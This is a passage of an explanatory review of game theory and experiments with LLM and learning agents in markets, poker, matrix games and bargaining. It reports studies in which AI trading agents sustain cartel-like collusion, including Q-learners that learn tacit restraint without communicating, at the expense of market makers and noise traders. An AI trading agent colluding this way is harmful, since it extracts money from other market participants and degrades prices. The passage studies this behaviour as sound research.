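| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In state 3, the first trader knows only that the state is 3 or 4, and calculates a two-thirds chance of a rise. The second trader knows only that it is 2 or 3, and calculates a two-thirds chance of a fall. If both traders are naive, they both accept, each expecting to win.

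Thinking one step ahead doesn't help, because the first trader can check that the second would accept in both state 3 and state 4, conclude that the acceptance reveals nothing, and accept anyway. A fully rational trader reasons further. In state 1 the second trader knows the state and refuses, because a rise is likely. So if the first trader has learned "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the state must be 2, where a fall is likely, and the first trader should refuse. By the same reasoning, the second trader refuses on learning "4 or 5". That leaves state 3 as the only one in which both accept. The odds there are even, so traders who are at all risk-averse refuse there too.

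The theorem is a useful benchmark for simulated markets. Ouyang and Sui's agents all start with the same cash and shares and know the same facts about dividends, so perfectly rational and cautious agents would have almost no reason to trade. An agent that pays 17 for a share worth 14 has either made a mistake or hopes to resell the share to an agent who will make a bigger one.

The economist David Glasner objected, in Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), that the theorem assumes every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so doesn't explain how prices form. The objection is fair, because if informed traders never trade, their information has no obvious way into the price. Economists usually add noise traders to their models so that trade occurs. Dow and Gorton, in *Noise Traders* (2006), describe these as agents that theorists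 have hypothesised.

### Why prices leave something to earn

Research costs money, and this alone prevents prices from reflecting everything that traders could know. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, considered a market with no noise. If some traders pay for information and trade on it, others can infer it from the price, so each paying trader would do better to stop paying and do the same. If nobody pays, the price contains none of this information, and any one trader can profit by paying. The market therefore has no equilibrium.

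This market has no equilibrium, which is different from having one that learners fail to find. The result doesn't contradict Nash's theorem, which covers finite games, because Grossman and Stiglitz's traders choose from a continuous range of quantities and each ignores their own effect on the price.

Random variation in the asset's supply (noise) restores the equilibrium, because traders who see a high price can't tell whether good news or scarce supply caused it. Traders then buy information until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off. Each extra informed trader lowers the reward for being informed, because the price reveals more of the information and fewer uninformed traders remain to profit from. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

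Their formulas give a neat expression for how much of the information the price reflects, as a squared correlation, when some traders are informed and others are not:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the information, $a$ measures traders' dislike of risk, and $n$ is the variation in returns that the information explains divided by the variation it doesn't. If the information explains half of the variation ($n=1$) and $ac=0.1$, the price reflects 78% of the information. Halving the cost raises this to 89%. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because more noise attracts more informed traders, whose orders exactly offset its effect.

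If LLM agents make research cheaper, the model predicts more accurate prices and smaller profits from having information. It also predicts less trading once nearly everyone is informed, because people with the same beliefs have little reason to trade with each other.

### Strategies that lose value as others adopt them

Trading strategies, like information, can lose value when many traders use them. In the minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose one of two groups, and each agent in the smaller group gets a point. Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated the game with 101 agents in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. A strategy specifies which group to join for each possible sequence of the last $m$ winning groups. Each agent receives two strategies at random and always plays the one that would have scored better so far.

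Each group contains about half the agents on average, so what matters is how much the split varies. With a 50 to 51 split, nearly half the agents score, but with a 25 to 76 split only about a quarter do. If every agent tossed a coin, the standard deviation of a group's size would be about 5. The simulated agents' split varied much more than this when their memories were short. The variation was lowest, and below the coin-toss level, at a memory of six rounds, then rose back towards that level with longer memories. For other numbers of agents, the result depended almost entirely on the ratio $2^m/N$, where $m$ is the memory length in rounds and $N$ is the number of agents. Savit and colleagues found the minimum near 0.5, and *Econophysics* (2009), a review of such models, puts it at 0.3374.

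Agents with short memories do badly because many of them favor the same group at the same time. Suppose a pattern of past winners appears, the agents split roughly evenly, and group 1 wins. Every strategy that chose group 1 gains a point. The next time the pattern appears, an agent joins group 1 if either of its two strategies recommends it, so about three quarters of the agents do, and they lose. The strategies that chose group 0 then gain a point, which evens the scores, and the cycle starts again.

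When the agents remembered four rounds, the last four winners did not help predict the next one, and no agent won significantly more than half the time. The market was efficient for its own players. But the last five winners did help predict the next one, and a newcomer with a longer memory could in principle exploit this. When the agents remembered six or more rounds, some of them did better than chance.

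J. Doyne Farmer proposed in *Market force, ecology, and evolution* that trading strategies resemble species, with the money invested in each strategy acting like a population. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulated a market with three strategies: value investors, who buy shares that look cheap relative to their dividends; trend followers, who buy what has been rising; and noise traders, who trade mostly at random. At equilibrium, noise traders hold about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. All three earn about 2.05% a year, barely more than the 2% from buying and holding the share.

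Near the equilibrium, each strategy earns less as its own share of the wealth grows. One extra percentage point of wealth share cuts the trend followers' return by about 0.19 percentage points and the value investors' by 0.11, but cuts the return of noise traders, who trade at random, by less than 0.01. Each strategy also earns more when either of the others grows, because one strategy's departure from equilibrium creates profit opportunities for the others.

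The pull back to equilibrium is extremely weak because investors move money according to past results, which are mostly luck. Scholl and colleagues measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. Telling a better strategy from a worse one with a confidence of $s$ standard deviations takes about $(s/\Delta S)^2$ years, where $\Delta S$ is the gap between their annual Sharpe ratios. With a gap of 0.1 and two standard deviations, that is $(2/0.1)^2 = 400$ years. After 200 simulated years, the division of wealth was often more than 20% away from equilibrium, and making investors chase results more eagerly barely changed how fast it got there.

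The delay is so long because the edge is small. By the same formula, a gap of 2 takes one year to confirm, so large errors should disappear much faster than small ones. The simulation also has no learning, so its three strategies stay fixed and only the money behind them changes.

At some divisions of wealth, the strategies profit from one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. With 80% of the money in trend following, 15% in value investing and 5% in noise trading, value investors profit from noise traders, trend followers profit from value investors, and noise traders profit from trend followers. The simulated market spent much of its time at divisions of wealth where such circles occur. But Scholl and colleagues leave open whether real markets have lasting oscillations, and in their model randomness obscures any regular cycle.

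Cheaper machine trading need not drive out weaker traders either. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) presents a model in which disciplined traders and traders who use rules of thumb each gain from the other's presence. In its main example, disciplined traders bear an extra cost of 0.4 and make up 37.5% of the market. Removing that cost, as AI might, raises their share to 62.5%, and the rule-of-thumb traders survive. This result depends on the assumption that rule-of-thumb traders benefit enough from having disciplined ones around. If many AI traders use similar data and models, crowding can reverse the effect. The market then has two stable states, and which one it reaches depends on its history.

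*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares the returns of trading strategies sold as actual products in tests on past data with their returns after launch. On average, returns did not fall more for strategies launched alongside many similar ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that crowding reduces returns, though the number of launches is a rough measure of how much money follows a strategy.

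### The Kyle market

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gave the standard model of how an informed trader makes money. An insider knows what an asset will be worth, and noise traders place random orders. A market maker sees only the sum of all orders, sets one price and takes the other side. Since it can't tell who ordered what, it raises the price by $\lambda$, the price impact, for each unit of net buying.

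Let $v$ be the asset's value, measured from its average, and let both $v$ and the noise traders' total order have a standard deviation of 1. An insider who orders $x$ expects to pay $\lambda x$ per unit and earns $(v-\lambda x)x$ on average, which is largest when $x = v/(2\lambda)$. Competition between market makers brings their average profit to zero, which happens at $\lambda = 0.5$. The insider then orders exactly $v$ and earns an average of 0.5 a period, all of it from the noise traders. Their orders help hide the insider's, which Kyle calls "camouflage". If the noise traders trade twice as much, the insider also trades and earns twice as much, and the distribution of prices stays the same.

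Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a repeated version of this market to test LLM agents. Two informed traders both know $v$, and a new value arrives each period. If the traders order $\beta_1 v$ and $\beta_2 v$, the first one's average profit is

$$\pi_1 = \beta_1\,[\,1-\lambda(\beta_1+\beta_2)\,].$$

Trader 1's best response is $\beta_1 = (1-\lambda\beta_2)/(2\lambda)$. In the Nash equilibrium, both traders use $\beta = 1/(3\lambda)$. A market maker that expects this breaks even at $\lambda = \sqrt{2}/3$, or about 0.471, so each trader has an intensity $\beta$ of 0.71 and earns 0.236 a period.

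The two traders could earn more by trading less intensely. Their joint profit is $B(1-\lambda B)$, where $B$ is their combined intensity, and is largest at $B = 1/(2\lambda) = 1.06$. If each trades at 0.53, the price moves less against them and each earns 0.265, exactly 9/8 of the Nash profit.

But if one trader stays at 0.53, the other does best at 0.80, where it earns 0.298, or 12.5% more than its share of the cartel's profit. The first trader's profit falls to 0.199, less than it would have earned from open competition.

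The table gives everyone's average profit per period. The first three rows keep the price impact at 0.471, as Tran and Yu do in their main LLM experiments.

| Situation | First trader | Second trader | Market maker | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (0.71 each) | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0 | −0.471 |
| Cartel (0.53 each) | 0.265 | 0.265 | −0.059 | −0.471 |
| First trader cheats (0.80 against 0.53) | 0.298 | 0.199 | −0.026 | −0.471 |
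| Cartel, after the market maker adjusts (0.50 each) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.500 |

Every row sums to zero, apart from rounding. While the price impact stays fixed, the noise traders lose the same amount whatever the informed traders do, so the cartel's extra 0.059 comes entirely from the market maker. The market maker set its pricing rule expecting aggressive informed trading. When the informed traders hold back, an order of a given size from them reflects a bigger gap between the asset's value and its average. A price impact of 0.471 then moves the price too little, so the market maker sells to them at too low a price and buys from them at too high a price.

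A market maker that keeps losing money would change its rule. If it infers that the informed traders are holding back, it raises the price impact to 0.5 and breaks even again. The cartel's best total trading intensity is then 1, the same as a lone insider's, and its members earn 0.25 each. The cartel's gain over competition shrinks from 12.5% to about 6%, and that gain comes from the noise traders. Prices also reflect only half of the variation in the asset's value under this cartel, compared with two thirds under competition.

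Traders in a zero-sum market can collude, but only at the expense of traders outside the cartel. If the market has only two traders, there is no outsider to exploit, so they can't gain jointly by colluding. Repeated trading doesn't change this, because threats of retaliation can sustain collusion only when there is a joint gain to protect.

### What keeps a cartel together

A cartel lasts only if cheating costs its members more in the future than it earns them today. Suppose that both traders hold back until one of them cheats, and then compete forever. If $\delta$ is the value today of a dollar earned next period, and $\pi^D$, $\pi^C$ and $\pi^N$ are the profits from cheating, the cartel and Nash play, holding back is worthwhile when

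$$\pi^D-\pi^C \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\pi^C-\pi^N).$$

A trader who cheats gains 0.033 once and then loses 0.029 in every later period. Traders can therefore sustain the cartel if $\delta \ge 0.529$, so even rather impatient traders could do so. The punishment need not last forever. At $\delta = 0.95$, two periods of competition are enough to deter cheating, but one is not.

The condition is harder to meet with more members, and for three traders the threshold is 0.571. The threshold also rises if the market maker adjusts, because collusion then adds less to profits. With a price impact of 0.5, a trader who cheats gains 0.031 but loses only 0.014 a period once competition returns, so the threshold is about 0.69.

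All of these thresholds assume that each trader can see what the other did. In Kyle's market, a trader sees only the price or the total of all orders. When the asset's value is 1, cheating adds 0.27 to that total, while the random noise has a standard deviation of 1. Even if one trader cheated in every period, its partner would need about 57 periods of data to detect the cheating at two standard deviations.

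Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can survive when its members can't observe one another's output. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

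No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still happen. The firms can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but they carry out the punishment because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. A period of fierce competition is therefore poor evidence that a cartel has broken down. Green and Porter also found that firms may produce more than a monopolist would, giving up some profit between price wars to make the wars rarer.

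Noise can prevent traders from sustaining a cartel, as a simple version of the Kyle market shows. Suppose the value is +1 or −1 with equal chances, the price impact is fixed at 0.471, and the traders compete forever once the total order goes too far in the direction of the value. With a trigger one standard deviation above the expected total, the punishment starts in 16% of periods when nobody cheats and in 23% when somebody does. Cheating adds only 7 percentage points to the risk, and false alarms would probably end the cartel soon anyway. At $\delta = 0.95$, even with the best choice of trigger, cheating reduces expected future profit by only about 0.011, a third of the 0.033 it earns. With perfect observation, the same traders could easily sustain the cartel.

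Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) reached the same conclusion in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using a richer version of Kyle's market. Their market maker also wants to avoid holding a large inventory, and some investors trade on the price and the asset's long-run value while ignoring current news. Collusion backed by a price trigger is impossible when there is a lot of noise trading. It is also impossible when there are few of these inattentive investors, however much noise trading there is. Informed traders must then trade cautiously just to protect the value of their information, so prices reveal too little about who is trading aggressively.

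Traders can end up with cartel-like profits without any threat of punishment. Dou and colleagues describe how learners come to underestimate the profit from aggressive trading. Their simulated traders used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and mostly repeats the best one. When noise makes an aggressive order do badly, the learner stops placing it and never finds out that the result was bad luck. When an order's estimate is too high, the learner repeats the order until the estimate comes down. The errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates of aggressive trading. In theory this kind of restraint can exist at any level of noise, and in the simulations it appeared where price triggers failed.

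Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that members of a trigger-price cartel had explicitly agreed on the scheme, because it was complex. Dou and colleagues' programs learned something close to it without communicating, when noise was low and there were many inattentive investors. If the cartel punishes cheating, a rival who starts trading at 0.80 gains for one period and then loses profits to the punishment. If its partner is only holding back out of habit, the rival earns 0.298 every period until the partner learns to respond.

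## Experiments on small games with known solutions

In small games such as rock-paper-scissors or simplified poker, a computer can find the best response to any strategy, so researchers can measure exactly how exploitable an LLM agent is.

Many studies report a weaker measure, an agent's results against opponents that the researchers chose. No opponent can win more than the best response does, so if the players take turns in each seat, an agent's average loss to any one opponent is a lower bound on its exploitability. This bound can be far too low. A player who always picks rock has an average loss of 0 against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, but its exploitability is 1. Tournaments have the same limitation. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six models played rock-paper-scissors for 50 rounds per pairing. The results rank the models against one another,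 but a new opponent could still beat them all.

### Calculating an equilibrium

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on zero-sum games with random payoffs. Each game was a square table of whole numbers with no name or story. The model wrote a mixed strategy for each player, and the researchers counted the pair as a success if its exploitability on their normalised scale was below 0.10. They drew 50 games of each size, took four answers per game and kept the best, so the success rates below overstate how often a single answer succeeds.

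| Success rate (%) | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal chance for every move | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safest fixed move | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Model after training on solved games | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Model after training on exploitability scores | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

The "safest fixed move" is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Always playing it beat the untrained model at every game size, partly because many small games can be played optimally without mixing moves. A 2×2 game with four different payoffs requires mixing only if the two highest payoffs lie on a diagonal, which happens a third of the time when payoffs are random.

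The pass mark is also lenient. In matching pennies, where the winner takes 1 from the loser, two players who each choose heads 59% of the time would pass, although a good opponent could win an average of 0.18 a round from either.

The untrained model scored perfectly on famous textbook games, and adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success rate on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that it was recalling answers rather than calculating them, which fits the evidence, though the strict answer format may account for some failures. The larger Qwen3-32B gave a readable answer only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

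Training on only 2×2 and 3×3 games helped the model with larger ones, both when it imitated a solver's answers and when it received only a score that rose as exploitability fell. The score-based method was less reliable. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point solved 58%, 40% and 14% of the 5×5 games.

At 12×12, both trained models failed almost completely. To test whether the size of the table was the cause, Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding moves that no sensible player would choose. The model trained on solved games succeeded on 95% of these. When they filled the rest of the table with random payoffs instead, it succeeded on 6%. It had learned to discard bad moves, but it couldn't weigh a dozen good ones. A trader choosing a price and a quantity has far more than a dozen options. An agent that can run code could instead use a standard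 solver, which finds the exact equilibrium of every game in the study.

The same paper proves that if no payoff changes by more than $d$, the total that the two players could gain by deviating from a fixed pair of mixed strategies changes by at most $2d$. So if rivals had nothing to gain by deviating before a small shift in market conditions, they can gain only a little after it. The equilibrium itself, however, can move a long way when payoffs change slightly.

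Nie and colleagues used exploitability as the training score partly because a more obvious method fails. Each of their model's answers contains a mixed strategy for both players, so a trainer could play the two strategies against each other and score the answer once in each role. The training method they used compares every score with the group's average and makes above-average answers more likely. Suppose two answers earn +3 and −1 as the first player, and therefore −3 and +1 as the second. The four scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the first answer a push of +1.34 for one role and −1.34 for the other. Both pushes act on the same text and cancel, so the model would learn nothing from the game. The problem disappears if each role produces its own text or has its own comparison group.

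### Choosing a mix and playing it

Nie and colleagues' model only had to write probabilities down, but a trader also has to act on them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found, as Yang and Zhang had, that a model may be able to do one but not the other. In a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, models without a randomising tool nearly always played the same move. Their choice depended on their own prize and on the order in which the prompt listed the moves. When the prompt told them which probabilities to use, they usually picked the move with the higher probability. A randomising tool largely fixed this problem, but the models still often chose the wrong probabilities.

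Games with unequal prizes are a good test because following one's own prize can be a mistake. In one such game, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 3 points from the second if both choose heads, wins 1 if both choose tails, and loses 1 if they differ. The second player expects the first to be drawn to the large prize and so avoids heads. In equilibrium, the first player chooses heads only a third of the time and wins a third of a point per round on average. A first player who always chooses heads loses a point every round to an opponent who always chooses tails.

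An opponent needed relatively few observations of a model's choices to earn more than its equilibrium payoff. What it learned could also help against other agents that run the same model with similar prompts. A rival trader could thus study a copy in private before trading against the original, which it can't do with a human. The paper leaves open whether adaptive opponents would learn to do this.

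Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to make it more predictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their move probabilities and countered the most likely move. Models with assistant training did worse than base models, which had learned only to continue text. The assistant-trained models heavily favored one move in some rounds, particularly after a win or a tie. Few human opponents could read a model's probabilities unless its weights were public.

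*String Seed of Thought* (2025) prompts a model to write a random string and derive its move from it. In matches of 100 games, this helped the model defend itself against bots that had access to the full history of both players' moves. The model was not given this history, so the experiment tested its defence and not its ability to profit from a predictable opponent.

### When frequencies match but moves are predictable

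Many experiments judge equilibrium play by counting how often each move appears. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) used one such measure, Nash distance, which is zero when the frequencies match an equilibrium, and warned of its main weakness. They had four models from 2024, two Llama and two Qwen, play copies of themselves for 50 rounds in several two-move games.

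In matching pennies, the three larger models had a Nash distance of 0.000 with randomness in text generation switched off. Both players alternated between heads and tails in step. The first player, who wins when the coins match, won all 50 rounds with Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and 46 with Qwen2.5-32B. The prompt had told the losing player that it wanted a mismatch, and it would have started winning if it had repeated a move just once.

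With ordinary randomness switched on, the larger models still alternated much of the time. When two different large models played each other, the Nash distance stayed at or below 0.04, but one side could finish up to 64 points ahead. The first seat had the advantage when the models answered directly, but the second seat had it in 11 of 12 pairings when they reasoned step by step. Neither side therefore seems to have been winning deliberately.

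A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors has the same weakness. Each move appears a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but an opponent who notices the cycle wins every round. Less predictable patterns can also be exploited. A player who never repeats a move but otherwise chooses at random still plays each move a third of the time. After rock, however, the next move must be paper or scissors, so an opponent who plays scissors wins or ties and earns 0.5 a round on average.

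A simple inequality covers all these cases. Let $p_t$ be the probabilities of a player's moves in round $t$, given everything that has happened so far, let $\bar p$ be their average over $T$ rounds, and let $u(a,p)$ be what an opponent earns by playing $a$ against $p$. Then

$$\max_a u(a,\bar p)\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a u(a,p_t).$$

Against a player who cycles through its moves, the best fixed reply earns 0, while a rival who forecasts each round earns 1. Against a player who never repeats its last move, they earn 0 and 0.5. A test based on move frequencies can understate how much a forecasting rival can earn, but never overstate it. Any serious test of a trading agent therefore has to let the opponent use the history of play.

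Measuring regret would have shown how badly the loser in matching pennies played. Either fixed move would have broken even against an opponent who played heads half the time, so a player that lost every round had a regret of 1 per round. Researchers have measured regret in language models since at least 2024, when the paper *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* appeared. But regret depends on the opponent, and a predictable player can have none until someone exploits the pattern.

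Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that the wording of a game changed how models played it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The three larger models cooperated in every round when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in 36% to 52% of rounds when the moves were called "Circle" and "Square". In 48 random games with neutral names, the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to an equilibrium in 42%, and Llama-3-70B never did. No model came near the equilibrium in any of the 12 games that required randomizing between moves. The matching-pennies prompt stated the 50/50 equilibrium, so correct frequencies there are weak evidence that a model worked them out.

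### Poker

Poker players hold private cards, and a good strategy has to bluff at the right rate. Kuhn poker is a version small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one of three cards, a jack, a queen or a king. The first player may bet another chip or check, which passes the turn. After a check, the second player may also bet. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and loses the pot. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

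Suppose an opponent makes every choice by tossing a coin. The best response is to bet at every opportunity, even with a jack, because the opponent folds half the time. If the opponent bets first, the best response is to call with a king or queen and fold a jack. This strategy's average winnings per hand, in chips, are as follows.

| Card | Acting first | Acting second |
|---|---|---|
| King | +1.50 | +1.75 |
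| Queen | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Jack | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Average | +0.50 | +0.42 |

The average over both seats, 0.458 chips a hand, is the exploitability of random play. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports the same figure, and 2.37 for Leduc hold'em, a larger game with six cards, a shared card and two rounds of betting. Leduc has 936 situations that a player can tell apart, few enough for *StratFormer* (2026) to compute a strategy with an exploitability below one millionth.

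In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on Leduc poker and a limited-bet form of Texas hold'em, scoring them by chips won against four existing programs. One of these, CFR+, computes a near-equilibrium strategy, and the other three learn by trial and error. Each pairing played 100 hands, made up of 50 deals played once from each seat, which removes some of the luck.

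All eight models lost to CFR+ at Leduc poker, by amounts ranging from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Results against programs trained by trial and error were mixed. GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from DQN and lost 22 to DMC. At Texas hold'em, o4-mini won 111 chips from DQN and lost 105 to NFSP, so its apparent skill depended on its opponent, as one would expect if poker strategies are partly non-transitive.

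These results come from play against chosen opponents, so they set only a lower bound on exploitability. A loss of 8 chips in 100 hands is a very low bound, and luck could explain it, since a single Leduc hand can move up to 14 chips. Playing an equilibrium opponent is also a poor way to detect habits. Such an opponent profits from plain errors, such as folding the best hand, but many players who bluff too often in a predictable way would lose nothing extra to it.

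Dai and colleagues also read the models' explanations and describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model reasons correctly and then acts otherwise. In one hand, the smallest Qwen model wrote that a ten and a three were weak and that it should fold, and then raised. A second language model graded 20 explanations per model from 0 to 2 on several criteria. On agreement between reasoning and action, the smallest model scored 1.53 at Leduc and o4-mini 1.85. On factual accuracy, they scored 0.18 and 1.56. The small model did sometimes act against its own reasoning, but it mainly misread the game, and its actions mostly followed from that mistaken reasoning.

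Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on expert play, with rewards based on regret, cut its loss to CFR+ at Leduc from 68.5 chips to 34. The researchers then built ToolPoker, in which the model calls a poker solver to decide what to do. ToolPoker lost 3 chips to CFR+ at Leduc and 5 to a similar near-equilibrium program at Texas hold'em. This is good evidence that a language model can learn when to call a solver and follow its advice. It does not improve the model's own strategic ability, because the strategy comes from the solver.

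Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tried to avoid using a solver during play, and used the much harder no-limit form of two-player Texas hold'em. A conventional program sorts the player's hand into one of 23 classes and the betting so far into one of about 60 patterns. It then adds matching advice to the prompt and removes options its rules classify as unreasonable, and the model chooses among the remaining options.

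Each agent played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The table lists losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with one standard error.

| Model | Model alone | Model with PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| No model, rules only | – | 132 ± 19 |

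For scale, a player who folds every hand to an opponent who always raises loses 750. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together lost less than half as much as either. The improvement is about 2.3 standard errors for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, which is fairly convincing, but only 1.2 for Opus 4.7.

Part of the benefit probably comes from preventing the models from misreading the table. In one hand from an earlier benchmark, Opus 4.6 held three fours but wrote that it had a king and a queen with "no pair".

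Li and colleagues describe the play as "expert-level", "without training or solvers". They base "expert-level" on a comparison with Slumbot, a champion program from 2018 that lost 194 to GTO Wizard in a separate test. The system uses no solver during play, but the experts who wrote its rules had spent years studying what solvers recommend.

These figures are again losses to a single opponent, which played near equilibrium and wasn't trying to exploit weaknesses. No-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response. The rules are also public, and a rival who studied them might win much more than 57, but nobody has reported trying this.

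### Auctions and bargaining

Card games involve little talk, but a trading agent may have to negotiate a price. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tested models against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games with known equilibria, and compared the results with equilibrium play. In several of these settings, the models conceded too much, gave in to pressure and were swayed by opening offers (anchoring). They also often reached outcomes that wasted possible gains.

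An agent that anchors on the other side's opening offer can lose its entire gain from a trade. In the earlier example, a machine is worth $40 to its seller and $100 to its buyer. If the buyer's agent opens at $40 and always agrees to meet the seller halfway, a seller who opens at $100 gets $70, and each side gains $30. A seller who opens at $160 gets $100 and takes the entire gain of $60. A seller who understands the agent's rule can therefore exploit it, even though it looks fair and produces sensible prices with sellers who don't.

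Distance from equilibrium is weaker evidence of exploitability in these games than in poker. In a public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone, and at equilibrium they typically contribute less than would be best for the group. A group that contributes more is further from equilibrium, but everyone is better off. Tests against adversarial opponents are therefore better evidence of exploitability, though they give only a lower bound, because a stronger adversary might do better.

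In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treated each LLM agent as a single strategy, estimated how the agents fared against one another at dividing a set of items, and calculated the equilibria of the resulting payoff table. At such an equilibrium, no player could gain by switching to another agent in the table. An agent outside the table might still exploit the whole group, but the method shows which agents survive competition with the others, something a ranking by average score can miss.

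### Training against a fixed opponent or against oneself

If an agent's habits are exploitable, its owner can train it further, and the choice of training opponent then matters. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) compared self-play with training against fixed opponents in tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The aim was to improve general reasoning, and self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

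| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its own version 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The fixed opponent in the table was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. As the model trained against it, its wins rose steadily, but its gains on other tests levelled off. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. In their view, the model found strategies that beat Gemini and stopped learning anything more general. The levelling-off supports this interpretation. The rise in wins would not be enough evidence by itself, because a model that was improving at the games in general would also beat Gemini more often.

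The self-play column is harder to interpret. A model that wins just over 50% of games against a recent version of itself could be improving slowly and steadily, standing still, or cycling through strategies, since a cycling model could narrowly beat its recent self at every check. SPIRAL's main results include no test that distinguishes these possibilities and no measure of exploitability.

In zero-sum self-play, the two players' rewards always sum to zero. The exact cancellation that Nie and colleagues describe doesn't occur in SPIRAL, because each seat produces its own text. But some seats have a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, and training can reward that advantage as if it were good play. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for that game and seat. Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning before it moved, and its explanations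 shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed overfitting to the games themselves. A language model wrote 26 new zero-sum games, and a model from a different family wrote its own version of each from the same description. The researchers rejected a game if the two versions ever gave different winners. Adding SPIRAL's three games gave 29 families of games and 336 variants. The model being trained first imitated a larger model's self-play, then trained through its own.

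On Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation raised the average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play raised it to 64.9%. With the amount of imitation data held fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. Self-play on the new games was unstable with SPIRAL's method of correcting for seats. Scores usually peaked within 40 steps, then fell below their starting point for most of the training. With hundreds of variants, the model played each one too rarely to give a reliable average for it, and a correction that used information from similar games worked better.

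Neither scores on mathematics and logic tests nor GameSmith's main results measure whether a model has become harder to beat or is cycling. Both projects could check this with little computation, because they train on Kuhn poker, and a computer can find the best response to a given Kuhn strategy almost instantly. A researcher could sample each saved model's choices many times in every situation, estimate the probability of each choice, and calculate the model's exploitability. If exploitability fell towards zero over training, self-play would be approaching equilibrium. If it rose and fell repeatedly while the model kept winning 51% of its games against its recent self, the model would probably be cycling.

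## Experiments in simulated asset markets

Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a market with twenty traders, so simulated markets don't yield exploitability figures like those for simplified poker. But they let researchers record every order over many rounds and rerun the same market with different traders. Such an experiment is good evidence about competition between agents only if the agents' profits come from one another and the agents can react to their rivals. Several of the best-known simulations fail one of these conditions.

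### The Agent Trading Arena

Ma and colleagues built the Agent Trading Arena to test how well models reason about unfamiliar numbers. At least nine agents trade three stocks and receive no outside news. Each agent has a name, an occupation and 100,000 in cash, and each stock has between 1,000 and 1,600 shares.

The agents' own trades move the prices. If a stock with $N$ shares stands at price $P$, and agents trade $Q$ shares at price $D$, the new price is

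$$P' = \frac{D\,Q\,F + P\,N}{Q\,F + N},$$

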